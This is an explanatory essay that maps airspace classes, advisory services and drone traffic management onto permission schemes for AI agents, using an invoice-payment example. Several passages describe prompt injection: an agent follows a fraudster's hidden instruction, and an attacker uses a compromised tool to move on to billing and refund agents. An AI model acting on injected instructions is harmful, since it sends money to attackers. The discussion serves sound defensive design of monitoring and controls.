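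The second agent could decline the suggestion, perhaps because the first had stalled, but it would have to report that it was going ahead. A pilot who declines advice becomes responsible for avoiding the other aircraft. Software cannot take responsibility in that sense, so the company would have to decide in advance which person or department does.

Procedural Service corresponds to a temporary restriction that the agents accept before they start. For example, one agent might handle suppliers A to M until 10.30 while the other handles N to Z. This would have prevented the double payment even if nobody could observe either agent at work. Dividing the invoices by email address would not have prevented it, because the supplier sent a copy to both addresses. The restriction covers only the agents that accept it. It does not cover a clerk who pays the invoice through the bank's website, just as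 Procedural Service does not cover the aircraft that never called the controller.

The rule against mixing services is useful for agents too. If a status feed occasionally catches a duplicate invoice, developers may start to rely on it and remove the agent's own check for duplicates. Each agent's settings should state which service it receives, and nobody should change that without telling the people who maintain the agent.

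All four services also assume that agents act on what they receive, and news of United 718 did not save TWA 2.

None of the four would stop the fraudster's invoice, because no other agent is involved. A supervisor might notice the new bank account, but perhaps only after the money had gone. By Raj's criteria, the payment belongs on the slow path because it affects an outside system. The invoice agent could read the mailbox, extract the details and compare the records without asking, then wait for approval before paying. A company would have to make the payment reversible to remove that approval safely, for example by scheduling all payments for the end of the day so that a supervisor could cancel one before then.

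### Why class F was meant to be temporary

The main objection to relying on advice comes from aviation's own rules, which treat class F, the one class built around an advisory service, as a stopgap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/1185* (2016) describes it as temporary until another classification can replace it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 SERA.6001(a)(8) Classification of airspaces* limits it to places where air traffic services are inadequate for full control but flight information alone would not be enough. Under this guidance, control should replace the advisory service as soon as possible, unless traffic changes so that pilots no longer need the advice.

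The CAA considers advisory service less safe than control because the unit providing it may not know about all the traffic. Pilots can also disregard the advice. *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2024), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lets pilots decide whether to follow a suggestion, as long as they report the decision without delay.

Britain used class F for many years on its advisory routes. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Replacement of Class F Airspace in UK Flight Information Regions* (2013) gives two reasons for ending it. ICAO audited the UK in 2009, found that it had no timetable for replacing the advisory service, and judged this an inappropriate use of the class. New European rules, due to apply in the UK from December 2014, would also prohibit Deconfliction and Procedural Services in class F. The notice mentions no collision or near miss,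 so Britain's withdrawal is weak evidence that the advice had failed in practice. The international rule behind the withdrawal does, however, rest on a judgement about safety.

The change took effect on 13 November 2014. The Civil Aviation Authority (2014) had published a plan that August, later superseded, to close five routes, convert four to class E airways, and partly close and partly convert another five. Only IFR flights would need a clearance on the new airways, as elsewhere in class E. But Van Wagenen (2014) reported in *CAA Announces Modifications to UK’s Class F Airspace* that VFR flights would have to carry a working transponder, which answers radar signals with the aircraft's identity and height. A pilot without one would have to make radio contact before entering.

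On these airways the CAA required some flights to get permission and the rest to identify themselves. A company could similarly require every agent that touches its payment records to identify itself, even if it is only reading them and needs no approval.

Britain no longer uses class F, the advisory class, but IFR pilots on the routes that returned to class G can still ask for advice under a Deconfliction Service. The Civil Aviation Authority (2026) is developing requirements for a new Lower Airspace Service. European rules still include class F, and EASA added guidance on it in May 2025, according to *Endringer SERA 2025*, a list of changes from Norway's aviation regulator, Luftfartstilsynet.

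### Whether software has the same excuse

Class F exists because some places lack the services needed for full control. That shortage is rare for routine checks in software, because a company can put a copy of the same rule checker in front of every tool. In the accounting system, a rule that refuses a second payment for the same invoice number would be more reliable than a warning to two agents. The objection succeeds where one organisation runs the system and can write the rule, and advice should be a stopgap there too.

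Adding more checkers inside the company does not solve the separate problem of incomplete information. The company's approver can see its own agents, but not the supplier's agents or everything the bank is processing. Judgement is also in short supply. A rule can compare an account number with a register, but it cannot establish whether an unfamiliar supplier is genuine. A person may be able to, but people have limited time for approvals. An approver who knows less than the agent can easily block a good action or clear a bad one. This is the best argument for advice, and it resembles class G airspace, where controllers do not know about all the traffic and do not give binding instructions.

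A pilot flying under visual flight rules in uncontrolled class G airspace can look out of the window. CAP 774 warns that Basic Service may not be appropriate in cloud, or when something else limits the pilot's view. An agent paying an invoice can do the equivalent of looking out by checking an independent source just before it acts, such as the supplier register or the bank's list of recent payments. If it has only the invoice to go on, it needs more than advice before it pays.

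## The case for graded classes that combine clearance and advice

The invoice agent can look up a purchase order without anyone's permission, but advice alone is not enough for a payment to a new account. A designer can therefore give each digital system its own rules instead of deciding whether agents in general need clearance. The agent would read one database freely, receive warnings while it works in another, and need clearance before it uses the bank system. Countries set rules for different parts of their airspace in the same way, before any aircraft takes off.

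Rules attached to a place last longer than rules attached to an agent. A company may switch its agent to a new model several times a year and add tools in between, and any of these changes could alter how the agent behaves. The bank's payment service changes far less, and a wrong payment does the same damage whichever model ordered it, so whoever writes the payment rules does not have to predict what the next model will do.

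Published rules also help everyone else who uses the system. If clerks know that no agent can alter a supplier's bank details, they don't have to recheck those details before each payment run. Developers can test an agent against the rules before the agent goes live. When an approver judges every request afresh, clerks and developers have to guess what the approver will allow.

### A class is a bundle of settings

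Each airspace class from A to G sets separate rules for who may enter, what equipment they need, who has to ask permission, who gets protection from whom, and how fast they may fly. The classes in the middle therefore don't fit on a single scale from strict to free. A light aircraft flying VFR, for example, needs a clearance in both class C and class D, but controllers separate it from other traffic in class C and not in class D.

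A regulator can also change one setting without changing the others, as Britain did when it added a transponder rule to class E airways. Pooleys (2018), a British publisher of pilots' guides, lists eight airways or parts of airways with this rule.

Permissions for agents don't fit a single scale either. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space, which is what it can reach and change, from its autonomy, which is how much it decides without a person. One agent might read any file without asking but be unable to edit any. Another might edit files and browse the web but need approval at every step. It is hard to say which agent has more permission.

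*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes a similar distinction between an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which could run all day unsupervised, and one with many tools, which might keep stopping for feedback.

Action space and autonomy don't specify who is protected from whom, the setting that matters most for the two agents that paid the same invoice.

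Five settings with only two positions each would allow 32 combinations, but ICAO uses just seven classes. Even seven can be too many to keep track of. IFALPA's *Airspace Classification* (2019), a leaflet from the international federation of airline pilots' associations, is a reminder to crews who may not know which class they are in. Some countries rarely publish their airspace structure, and some charts print it in faint grey. A pilot who accepts a shortcut away from an airway may enter class G without realising it. Software could avoid this problem because a system can send its rules to an agent's harness at login, and the harness can check them before each tool call.

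### How a piece of sky gets its class

ICAO defines the classes but, as IFALPA notes, does not tell countries where to use them. An airway may be class A in one country and class G in another. The British government requires the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to publish a national policy, classify airspace under it, and publish the classifications. The CAA bases the class on the service to be provided. Airspace where controllers will provide a control service to IFR flights becomes a control area or control zone. If they will also provide that service to VFR flights, the airspace must be class B, C or D.

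The United States sets numerical traffic thresholds for class B airspace, which surrounds its busiest airports. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Class B Airspace Planning*, an airport can qualify with 300,000 take-offs and landings a year, at least 240,000 of them by airlines and air taxis, and 5 million boarding passengers. But the FAA also assesses the risk of a mid-air collision, and class B must be necessary to correct a problem that nothing else would solve. Before designing the area, the agency must form a committee of local airspace users and consider its recommendations, according to the FAA's *Section 3. Class B Airspace Processing*.

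Regulators also need a way to remove controls. The CAA must seek to keep controlled airspace to the minimum that a high standard of safety requires, a duty the British Gliding Association quoted in its consultation response (BGA, 2020). Every two years, the CAA decides whether to review its classifications, and it can delay the review for up to a year if it lacks the resources. The association complained that the draft procedure had so many caveats that the CAA could avoid reclassifying any airspace. In the United States, the FAA's *JO 7400.2P CHG 3* (2024) added a procedure for revoking class C airspace.

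Over-classifying airspace can push pilots onto worse routes. The British Gliding Association's *Airspace Classification Review Examples* (2020) describes controlled airspace where commercial flights averaged one movement every three and a half hours in the first week of February. Glider pilots who wanted to cross it needed a clearance, which meant being competent on the radio and preferably having a transponder. Those who went around used a very congested route with poorer gliding conditions. The association has an obvious interest in open airspace, but a similar problem could arise in a company that required approval to read an ordinary price list. Staff would copy the list into an uncontrolled spreadsheet, and the agents would use that.

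### Equipment and licences

Aircraft with better equipment can enter more kinds of airspace. Normally only IFR flights may enter class A, so the aircraft needs suitable instruments and the pilot needs an instrument rating. Some requirements are specific to one area. Under US regulations, student pilots may fly solo in a class B area only if they have trained in that area and have an instructor's endorsement from the previous 90 days.

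The most basic equipment for an agent is an identity of its own. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes how people commonly share their own passwords with agents. This makes it hard for the system to distinguish the agent from the person, as if an aircraft's transponder were broadcasting another aircraft's identity. Fisher and Galluzzo want agents to have their own credentials, tied to their operators, and tokens that work only for a narrow purpose and a short time.

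A bank could require such credentials for entry. An agent with only its user's password might still read public exchange rates but could not order a payment. Its developers would then have a reason to equip it with the credentials, just as a pilot who wants to cross busy airspace has a reason to buy a transponder.

### Schemes that grade the agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by what is left for the user to do. In its main example, a user asks for a report on how people in the United States use generative AI. The model, tools and request are the same at every level, and only the division of work between user and agent changes.

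| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | The plan and the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan directly and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for direction | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but cannot take over |
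| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approves, refuses or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

The essay proposes that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, issue autonomy certificates based on these levels. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that it operates at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and certify the agent's maximum level. Each certificate would cover one set of technical specifications and one operating environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the model, adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, though renewal could be faster for minor updates.

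The proposed test measures how much help an agent needs, but the certificate is supposed to limit how much the agent does without asking. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then gives it more help in each round until it completes enough of its tasks. An agent that succeeds with no help counts as level 5, the highest level. A highly capable agent that its developers designed to consult the user might still receive that level. The essay argues that capability and autonomy are separate, so the test would need to record when the agent chose to ask as well as when it needed to.

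A certificate would be useful as a licence, but it could not replace rules for the systems an agent enters. The bank can learn from a "Level 4" certificate that the invoice agent asks a person before consequential actions, but not which actions the developer considered consequential, or whether a payment of £8,400 was one of them.

According to IMDA, MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, also sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at low levels go through a quick internal review. The company has yet to enable the highest levels and is first building a program to enforce its policies while agents run.

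### Schemes that grade the action or the place

IMDA's own framework has no numbered tiers. It lists factors that make some uses of agents riskier than others, including access to sensitive data, the ability to change records as well as read them, and actions that are hard to reverse. Organisations have to combine these factors themselves.

Dayos, a software company in Singapore, graded each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into Tier 1, where the agent proposes a fix and the employee who asked for help confirms it. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. In Tier 2, about 30% of requests, the agent can diagnose problems such as broken connections between systems, but an engineer has to approve the repair. The agent does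 not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. IMDA's case study gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how well the boundaries work.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, six cyber-security agencies in all, also recommend grading actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They suggest requiring approval from several AI agents when the stakes are moderate, and from a person as well when the stakes are high. Agents running on the same model may all fall for the same injected instruction, so their agreement may be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

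Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, bases permissions on both the action and the project. By default, it can read files without asking, while permission to edit them lasts for one session. Users can loosen or tighten these defaults for each project. A website of internal documents might allow routine edits, while a project with access to live systems or passwords would require more approvals. Of these schemes, this one is the most like airspace, because the rules for the same edit by the same agent depend on where it takes place.

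NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST has since published a summary of them. This work could supply the equipment that a class requires, but NIST has not proposed any classes, so someone else would have to draw them up.

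### Five classes for the invoice agent

The table below was made for this reference, and no company or agency uses it. The classes have names instead of letters because they do not form a single scale.

| Class | Systems | Entry conditions | Approval | Logging | What other users may expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Mailbox, supplier's portal | Agent's own identity, read-only credential | None | Messages and pages the agent read | No agent sends or changes anything |
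| Reference | Purchase orders, supplier register | Own identity, read-only credential, limit on requests per minute | None | Records the agent read | No agent changes a record |
| Shared | Invoice records in the accounting system | Own identity, ability to receive warnings, write access to invoice records only | None for changes a clerk can undo, but the agent must first mark the invoice as in hand | Every change, with the previous value | A warning if someone else has the invoice in hand, but no guarantee |
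| Cleared | Bank payments | Own identity, credential for one payment that expires in ten minutes | A program checks every payment against the register and earlier payments. A person also approves the first payment to any account and any payment over £10,000 | Request, decision and bank's reply, in a log that agents cannot edit | No second payment for the same invoice, whoever orders it |
| Closed | Changes to suppliers' bank details, approval rules and logs | People only | An agent may suggest a change. A person checks it independently before making it | Who made the change and why | No agent has made a change |

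The supplier register appears under two classes because replacing a bank account number can do harm, while reading it does not. Similarly, the air above a single town may be class G near the ground and class A higher up.

The agent reads the emailed invoice in Outside and the purchase order in Reference, then marks the invoice in Shared as being processed. When the second agent opens its copy, it gets a warning and moves on to another invoice. If it ignores the warning and orders the payment anyway, the check in Cleared blocks it, because the program has already approved a payment for that invoice number. This works only if clerks' payments go through the same check. The mark in Shared also has to expire after, say, half an hour, or an agent that crashes could leave a supplier unpaid.

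The fraudster's invoice fails in Cleared because the new account is not on the register, and the agent cannot add it. A genuine new supplier's invoice is also blocked until someone in the accounts department confirms the account details, using a phone number that did not come from the invoice, and then approves the first payment. The supplier is paid later, but the company does not have to refuse the payment outright, whereas NOMOS refused a genuine bill.

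A review every two years, like the CAA's, would be too slow for these classes. The company should review a system's class whenever it connects a new agent or tool to that system, or when another system starts to rely on its records.

### When one action spans two classes

Under FAA regulations, when two airspace designations overlap, the rules of the more restrictive one apply. The regulations rank the classes for this purpose, with class A as the most restrictive.

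The classes for the invoice agent have no such ranking. Cleared has the stricter approval rule, but only Shared requires an agent to mark the invoice before starting. Suppose the accounting software has a single command, "approve and pay", that updates the invoice record and sends the order to the bank. The safest approach is to apply the stricter of the two classes' requirements for each setting. The agent would then have to mark the invoice, obtain the single-use credential and pass the payment check, and the software would keep both kinds of log.

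Sometimes the requirements are incompatible. A command that reads an email and pays the attached invoice would fall under both Outside, which is read-only, and Cleared, which exists for making payments, so the company would have to split the command in two. Splitting also helps when a tool mixes routine and risky functions. If the strictest rule covers a whole tool that can both look up orders and pay invoices, every look-up needs a payment clearance.

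Even a combined action that passes every check can fail halfway. The bank might accept the payment just before the accounting system crashes, leaving the invoice marked as unpaid. The payment check therefore needs a record of approved payments that is separate from the accounting system.

Computer-use agents are a strong argument for grading places rather than tools. IMDA describes these agents as operating a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. This single tool reaches every class, so a rule about tools is of little use: the agent uses the same click to open a message and to send money. But the bank receives a payment order however the agent sends it, and can apply its rules to that order.

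### When a low-risk system leads to a high-risk one

In one scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a company uses an agent to sort customers' support requests. The company connects an outside scheduling tool to the agent without carefully reviewing the tool's permissions, and gives the tool broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the tool. The agent relies on saved permission decisions, so it can call account functions that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

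A pilot can fly freely in class G airspace but has to call the controller before entering a neighboring class D zone. Digital systems need the same check at each boundary, at the moment of entry. A credential that lets an agent read a mailbox should not also give it access to a bank account. The agencies also recommend separating high-risk agents into distinct domains and strictly controlling handoffs between agents.

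These measures stop an intruder from carrying access from one system into another, but false information can cross the same boundary without any credential. Suppose the company adds a purchasing agent that turns emailed requests into purchase orders. A dishonest supplier on the register emails a request for goods that nobody wants and later sends an invoice for them. The invoice matches the order and the account is on the register, so the program clears the payment, even though neither agent has stolen a credential.

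The mistake was to let an agent write purchase orders as if they were low-risk records. Because the payment check relies on these orders, creating one is nearly as consequential as making a payment, so it belongs in Cleared. The company has to classify a system by what depends on its records as well as by what the system can do directly. The airspace model helps little here, because an aircraft in class G endangers traffic in class A mainly by flying into it. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data could move through all the connected workflows.

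Dayos's tiers may contain a similar route. The company puts password resets in Tier 1 because it can reverse them. But a fraudster who tricks the agent into resetting an employee's password could use the account before anyone reversed the change. Reversibility protects a company only if it notices the mistake in time, and it is unclear from the case study whether Dayos's other checks would stop this kind of fraud.

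MSD has taken a blunter approach to agents built into other companies' software. By default, it restricts them to their own vendor's products, because vendors may not have thoroughly tested actions that cross between platforms. This closes many indirect routes but also rules out much useful work. If the invoice agent were built into the accounting software, it could not reach the mailbox or the bank.

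## The case for shared plans without a central controller

A company can set classes for the systems it runs, but it cannot tell a supplier's agents to wait. Drone delivery companies have a similar problem over Dallas. Several fleets use the same low airspace, no controller keeps them apart, and none of the companies has authority over the others. The companies therefore share flight plans, which software compares so that operators can remove conflicts before take-off. The regulator sets the rules and approves the operators, but does not direct individual flights.

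AI agents that belong to different companies could do the same. Suppose at 10.02 the invoice agent is about to pay the £8,400, while the supplier's agent is about to cancel that invoice and issue a smaller one because some goods came back. Neither company's approver can see what the other company's agent is doing. If both agents had to announce changes to a shared invoice before making them, each would learn of the other's plan before the payment went out. Each company would still control its own agent, and nobody would need to oversee the whole task.

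### Free flight

Aviation considered a bolder version of this idea in the 1990s. US airlines complained that fixed airways rarely followed the shortest route, and that controllers sometimes refused changes that would have been safe. From 1994 they promoted "free flight", in which crews flying under instrument rules would choose their own path and speed in flight. Controllers would restrict them only for specific reasons, such as keeping aircraft apart or keeping traffic within an airport's capacity. Each aircraft would use satellite navigation to find its position more precisely than radar could, and would broadcast that position to nearby aircraft.

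The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) examined the plan and distinguished the freedom to choose a route before departure from the freedom to manoeuvre around other aircraft without a controller's guidance. One simulation of cross-country routes suggested that free flight could cut fuel use by 6%, or save an average of 15 minutes for the same fuel. But under an existing scheme that let airlines file preferred routes, such savings could disappear because several aircraft would request the same good route, bunch together on it and slow one another down. Controllers sent some back to the route they had wanted to avoid, after a considerable delay.

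The evidence on safety was limited. In a simulation by Endsley and colleagues, when pilots had the most authority, aircraft lost separation more often and controllers had a poorer grasp of the traffic. The panel warned that researchers would struggle to collect enough data of this kind because the dangerous cases are rare.

The panel's main objection to free flight was that people might not know who was in charge. Authority would move between pilots, airline dispatchers and controllers during a flight, and two of them might take conflicting actions near each changeover. Controllers would still be responsible for overall safety and would have to step in when pilots could not agree. An aircraft without the new equipment would also put the others at risk. The panel concluded that controllers on the ground should keep authority for separating aircraft. It favoured many more direct routes but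 wanted those routes to stay fixed. Pilots would manoeuvre first and report afterwards only in a few cases, such as a collision alarm.

### How drones share their plans

Drone traffic management avoids some of these problems. The operator is responsible for the flight from start to finish, so authority does not pass to someone else in mid-air. Operators also file their intentions, so others don't have to guess them. A collision between two small drones is unlikely to kill anyone in the air, although the wreckage could hit someone on the ground.

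The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team's *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model*, a nonbinding research document, describes how the system should work. It covers drones of up to 55 pounds, at first mainly below 400 feet in class G airspace.

An operator first draws the space its drone needs as a chain of volumes, each with an outline on the ground, a minimum and maximum height, and a start and end time. The operator's service supplier, which may be the operator itself, adds buffers for things like navigation error and the time others would need to react. It then shares the enlarged volumes with the other suppliers, and software compares them with every other plan filed for the area. Removing conflicts at this stage is called strategic deconfliction.

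Here is an invented example, with distances measured from a depot and the buffers already included.

| | Drone A | Drone B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres east | 0 to 800 | 600 to 700 | 600 to 700 |
| Metres north | 0 to 100 | 0 to 900 | 0 to 100 |
| Height in feet | 150 to 250 | 200 to 300 | 200 to 250 |
| Time | 10.02 to 10.06 | 10.05 to 10.08 | 10.05 to 10.06 |

Two ranges overlap if the later start comes before the earlier end. The later start time is 10.05 and the earlier end time is 10.06, so the times overlap by a minute. The plans conflict only if all four ranges overlap, as they do here. Drone B could remove the conflict by leaving one minute later or flying 50 feet higher.

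The drones might have missed each other anyway, since the test compares reserved space, not actual positions. Dividing a route into short volumes reduces how much airspace is reserved unnecessarily. If drone A had reserved its whole route as one block until 10.20, drone B would have had to wait 15 minutes for the same airspace.

An operator whose flight plan conflicts with another operator's can change the plan and file again, or have its software negotiate with the other operator's. It can also fly as planned if it has another way to avoid a collision in flight and everyone involved knows about the conflict. A drone operator can therefore go ahead when a controller would refuse a clearance. Public safety drones have priority, and the document calls for a wider priority scheme but doesn't set one out.

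### When a drone leaves its plan

During the flight, the drone reports its position and the supplier checks it against the plan, a process called conformance monitoring. The supplier alerts the operator if the drone leaves the planned space, crosses either of the two buffers around it, or stays outside for too long.

A drone that strays becomes "non-conforming" and returns to "active" if it gets back inside. If it strays badly or for too long, the supplier declares it "rogue". A rogue drone cannot become active again and must abandon its mission. The supplier announces each change of status to nearby operators, who may have to move.

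The monitoring also discourages operators from filing plans that are too tight. A small volume is less likely to conflict with anyone else's, but a gust of wind may carry the drone out of it.

Operators can buy further help for conflicts that arise in flight. The simplest service shows other aircraft on a map, much as a British Traffic Service reports them by radio. A fuller service suggests a range of manoeuvres or recommends a single one, and the operator normally still decides. More automated software can revise the drone's flight plan mid-flight and check it against other operators' plans.

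### Competitors in the same sky

The system is already in commercial use. *Scaling up drone operations*, by CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers, describes how it began in Dallas. The FAA asked operators to propose ways to reduce the risk of drone collisions. Companies that flew there, or expected to, set up technical and operational committees and agreed on shared principles. They did not depend on any government service or on data from air traffic control. The FAA then formally accepted their deconfliction service. It started with four service providers, and some 15 companies now offer around 5,000 flights a day.

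Drone traffic management supported 500,000 US flights in the first five months of 2026. Flytrex, a drone delivery company, announced in June that it was sharing airspace with other operators on nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month, according to sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026).

These figures show that competitors will share plans on a large scale when they all need the same airspace. They provide little evidence about safety, because CANSO gives no count of conflicts, near misses or collisions. CANSO's account also relies heavily on Reinaldo Negron, who runs traffic management at Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company. Negron contrasts Dallas with Europe's more top-down approach, under which the first service provider received its certificate only in 2025. Wing helped write the Dallas rules, so Negron can be expected to prefer them.

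### The proposed American rules

American operators who fly drones beyond the pilot's sight rely on what NBAA's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025) calls a "web of waivers and exemptions". In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules to replace it. Part 108 would govern the operators and Part 146 the companies that supply their traffic data.

According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operator under Part 108 would need approval for its intended flight area and have to state the boundaries and the approximate number of daily flights. A permit would be enough for a small, lower-risk fleet. Larger fleets, or heavier and faster drones, would need a certificate, with a fuller review and more oversight. Certified operators would employ flight coordinators to watch the drones and intervene if necessary. Every operator would have to report certain failures to the FAA, including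 malfunctions that send a drone into an unauthorised area and breakdowns of the data service.

Part 146 would also require the data providers to be certified. They would watch for potential collisions and check that drones keep to their plans. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* compares their proposed legal status to that of flight schools. The FAA would require their services to meet industry standards after vetting and testing. An operator could act as its own provider. That saves money, but a company could then be monitoring its own drones' compliance, so the certification has to be rigorous.

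The rules are not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing the final version since 10 July. The legal deadline for publishing it is 7 December 2026.

### Who gives way to whom

Sharing plans protects only the aircraft that share them, and many at low altitude don't. A glider or an old helicopter may not broadcast its position. The FAA proposed to give drones under Part 108 the right of way over crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position, was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or was in class B or C airspace. Drones would also have to yield over the most densely populated areas.

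More than half of about 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed this change, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). Critics objected that the right of way would vary confusingly from place to place, and doubted that crewed aircraft could yield to drones in practice. A pilot has to see a drone to avoid it, and small drones are hard to spot from a cockpit. The helicopter association VAI warned in *Part 108* that without revision the rule would create "the potential for midair collision" instead of reducing it. AIN (2026) reported that by March 2026 the FAA's head of rulemaking put the total at about 4,000 comments, 2,000 to 3,000 of them from operators of helicopters, gliders, parachutes and ultralights.

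Many commenters would rather have crewed aircraft carry a cheap, portable device that broadcasts their position. A smaller group thinks drone companies should bear more of the cost by fitting their drones with sensors that detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting. In January the FAA reopened the consultation for 14 days, mainly to ask about the devices.

A related dispute is about how much planning can achieve. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported in 2026 that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree on whether to resolve conflicts before take-off (strategic deconfliction) or during flight (dynamic deconfliction). Planning suits a delivery drone flying a known route to a known address better than an emergency flight, whose crew may have to change course. Commercial UAV News describes the FAA's approach as combining plans before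 the flight with timely messages during it when the mission changes. The FAA-NASA team also wanted both unless the risk was low, since a drone that loses its data link can no longer receive revised plans.

The invoice agent has the same problem with a clerk who pays through the bank's website and files no plan. Making the clerk give way would be unreasonable, so the agent still has to check the bank's recent payments before it pays, even when the shared plans show no conflict.

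### Infrastructure outside the agents

The Dallas companies know one another, and the FAA knows all of them, but an agent that arrives at a supplier's portal could belong to anyone. Before the supplier can rely on the agent's plan, somebody has to establish whose agent it is and what happens if it doesn't follow the plan.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems and protocols for this purpose. These would sit outside the agents, so they would not depend on one developer's model. For identity and attribution, an agent could carry an identifier with information about it, and its actions could be tied to an accountable person or company. Certification would let others check claims about how the agent behaves.

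The proposal also covers commitments and incident response. Commitment devices would let agents make promises that others can enforce. For example, the supplier's agent could promise not to alter an invoice for two minutes, and its owner could forfeit a deposit if the agent broke that promise. After an incident, people would need a way to report what an agent had done and, where possible, reverse it.

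A system of shared plans must first establish who runs each agent, because false plans are easy to file. A dishonest firm could create a thousand agents and have them reserve records it never meant to use, just to hold up a competitor. A drone operator that tried this would risk its FAA approval. Agents have no comparable regulator, so the owners of the shared systems would have to exclude offenders themselves, which works only if an offender cannot return under a new name.

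### What an agent would file

The left column below draws on the details the FAA-NASA team recommends for a drone's plan. The right column is an invented equivalent for the invoice agent.

| Drone's plan | Invoice agent's plan |
|---|---|
| Flight's unique identifier | Plan number, tied to the agent and the company that answers for it |
| Outline on the ground, minimum and maximum height | The records it will change: invoice INV-2071, and one payment of £8,400 |
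| Start and end time | 10.02 to 10.04 |
| Order of the volumes | Mark the invoice, pay it, record the payment |
| Whether the plan follows a route or covers an area | Whether it lists exact steps or a group of records to work within |
| Alternative landing place | If interrupted, mark the payment "unconfirmed" and alert a clerk |
| Time the drone actually released the space | Time the agent actually released the invoice |

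Two such plans would conflict if they involved the same record at overlapping times and at least one agent meant to change it. Databases have long used similar tests to stop two programs from corrupting the same data. The supplier's plan to cancel the invoice at 10.02 would conflict with the company's plan to pay it, so one of the agents could wait.

Conformance monitoring would compare the agent's tool calls with its plan. If the agent looked up an extra purchase order, the monitor could record the deviation and let it continue. If the agent tried to pay a second account, the monitor could classify it as rogue, withdraw its credential and alert the other companies. The monitor would need to receive each call before it ran, because a payment order takes effect almost at once, whereas a drone that leaves its volume usually has some distance to travel before it hits anything.

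Many agents could not file a useful plan at the start of a task. A delivery drone's route does not depend on what is in the parcel, but an agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. In the Progent example, a plan filed before the agent opened Alice's email would have left out Slack, so the agent would have become non-conforming by doing what its user asked. It could have reserved every tool it might need, but then it would have blocked other agents needlessly.

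The agent could instead read first and file later. Two agents can read the same purchase order without interfering with each other, so only changes need a plan. By the time the invoice agent is ready to pay, it has the account, the amount and the invoice number, and can file a short, exact plan for the last few steps. It should check the invoice again after filing, in case somebody has changed it.

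Sharing plans in advance works less well for an agent that finds out what to change as it works. A programming agent may edit one file, run a test, and discover that it has to edit three more. It could file a new plan after every test, or reserve a whole folder for half an hour, as a drone might reserve the field it is surveying. Reserving the folder is simpler, but everyone else has to stay out of files that the agent may never open.

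Filing a plan late also does nothing to stop fraud. An agent that has followed the fraudster's hidden instruction will file a plan that names the fraudster's account, then send the money as planned.

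## The case for tying permission to data and purpose instead of place

Clearances, warnings, classes and shared plans all depend on where an agent is acting and who else is there. Many prompt injection researchers would start from the information instead, and ask where it came from, who may receive it, and whether the user's task calls for it.

Controllers judge only whether a flight fits with other traffic, but an approver for an AI agent must also consider what an action is for. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes a tool call that fits the tool's required format from one that is permitted for "the relevant task, purpose, and destination". An email telling a supplier how much cash the company has left can be correctly formatted and conflict with no other action, yet nobody at the company would allow it.

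Cox (2026) similarly argues in *The Control Tower Fallacy* that an airport with only a tower would be unsafe, because the tower directs aircraft but doesn't screen passengers or check the caterer's staff. Cox works for Workato, a software vendor with an interest in selling the other safeguards, but the description of the tower's job is accurate.

### How agents differ from aircraft

An aircraft is in only one place at a time, but the invoice agent may have a mailbox, an accounting system and a bank session open at once, under three sets of rules. The company can also start twenty copies of the agent within a minute, and an approver who has cleared "the invoice agent" may not know how many copies are running.

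A controller needs little more than position, height and speed to work out which flights conflict, but the effect of an email depends on its content. An email sent with the same tool, from the same account to the same supplier, is harmless if it reads "we have received your invoice" and a serious leak if it lists what the company pays the supplier's competitors.

Distance between aircraft gives pilots time to avoid a collision. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so a five-mile gap leaves them about 19 seconds, and a controller can see the gap shrinking long before that. Digital records have no such distance. Account numbers that differ by one digit can belong to unrelated people, and a payment to the wrong one is a full error, however close the numbers are.

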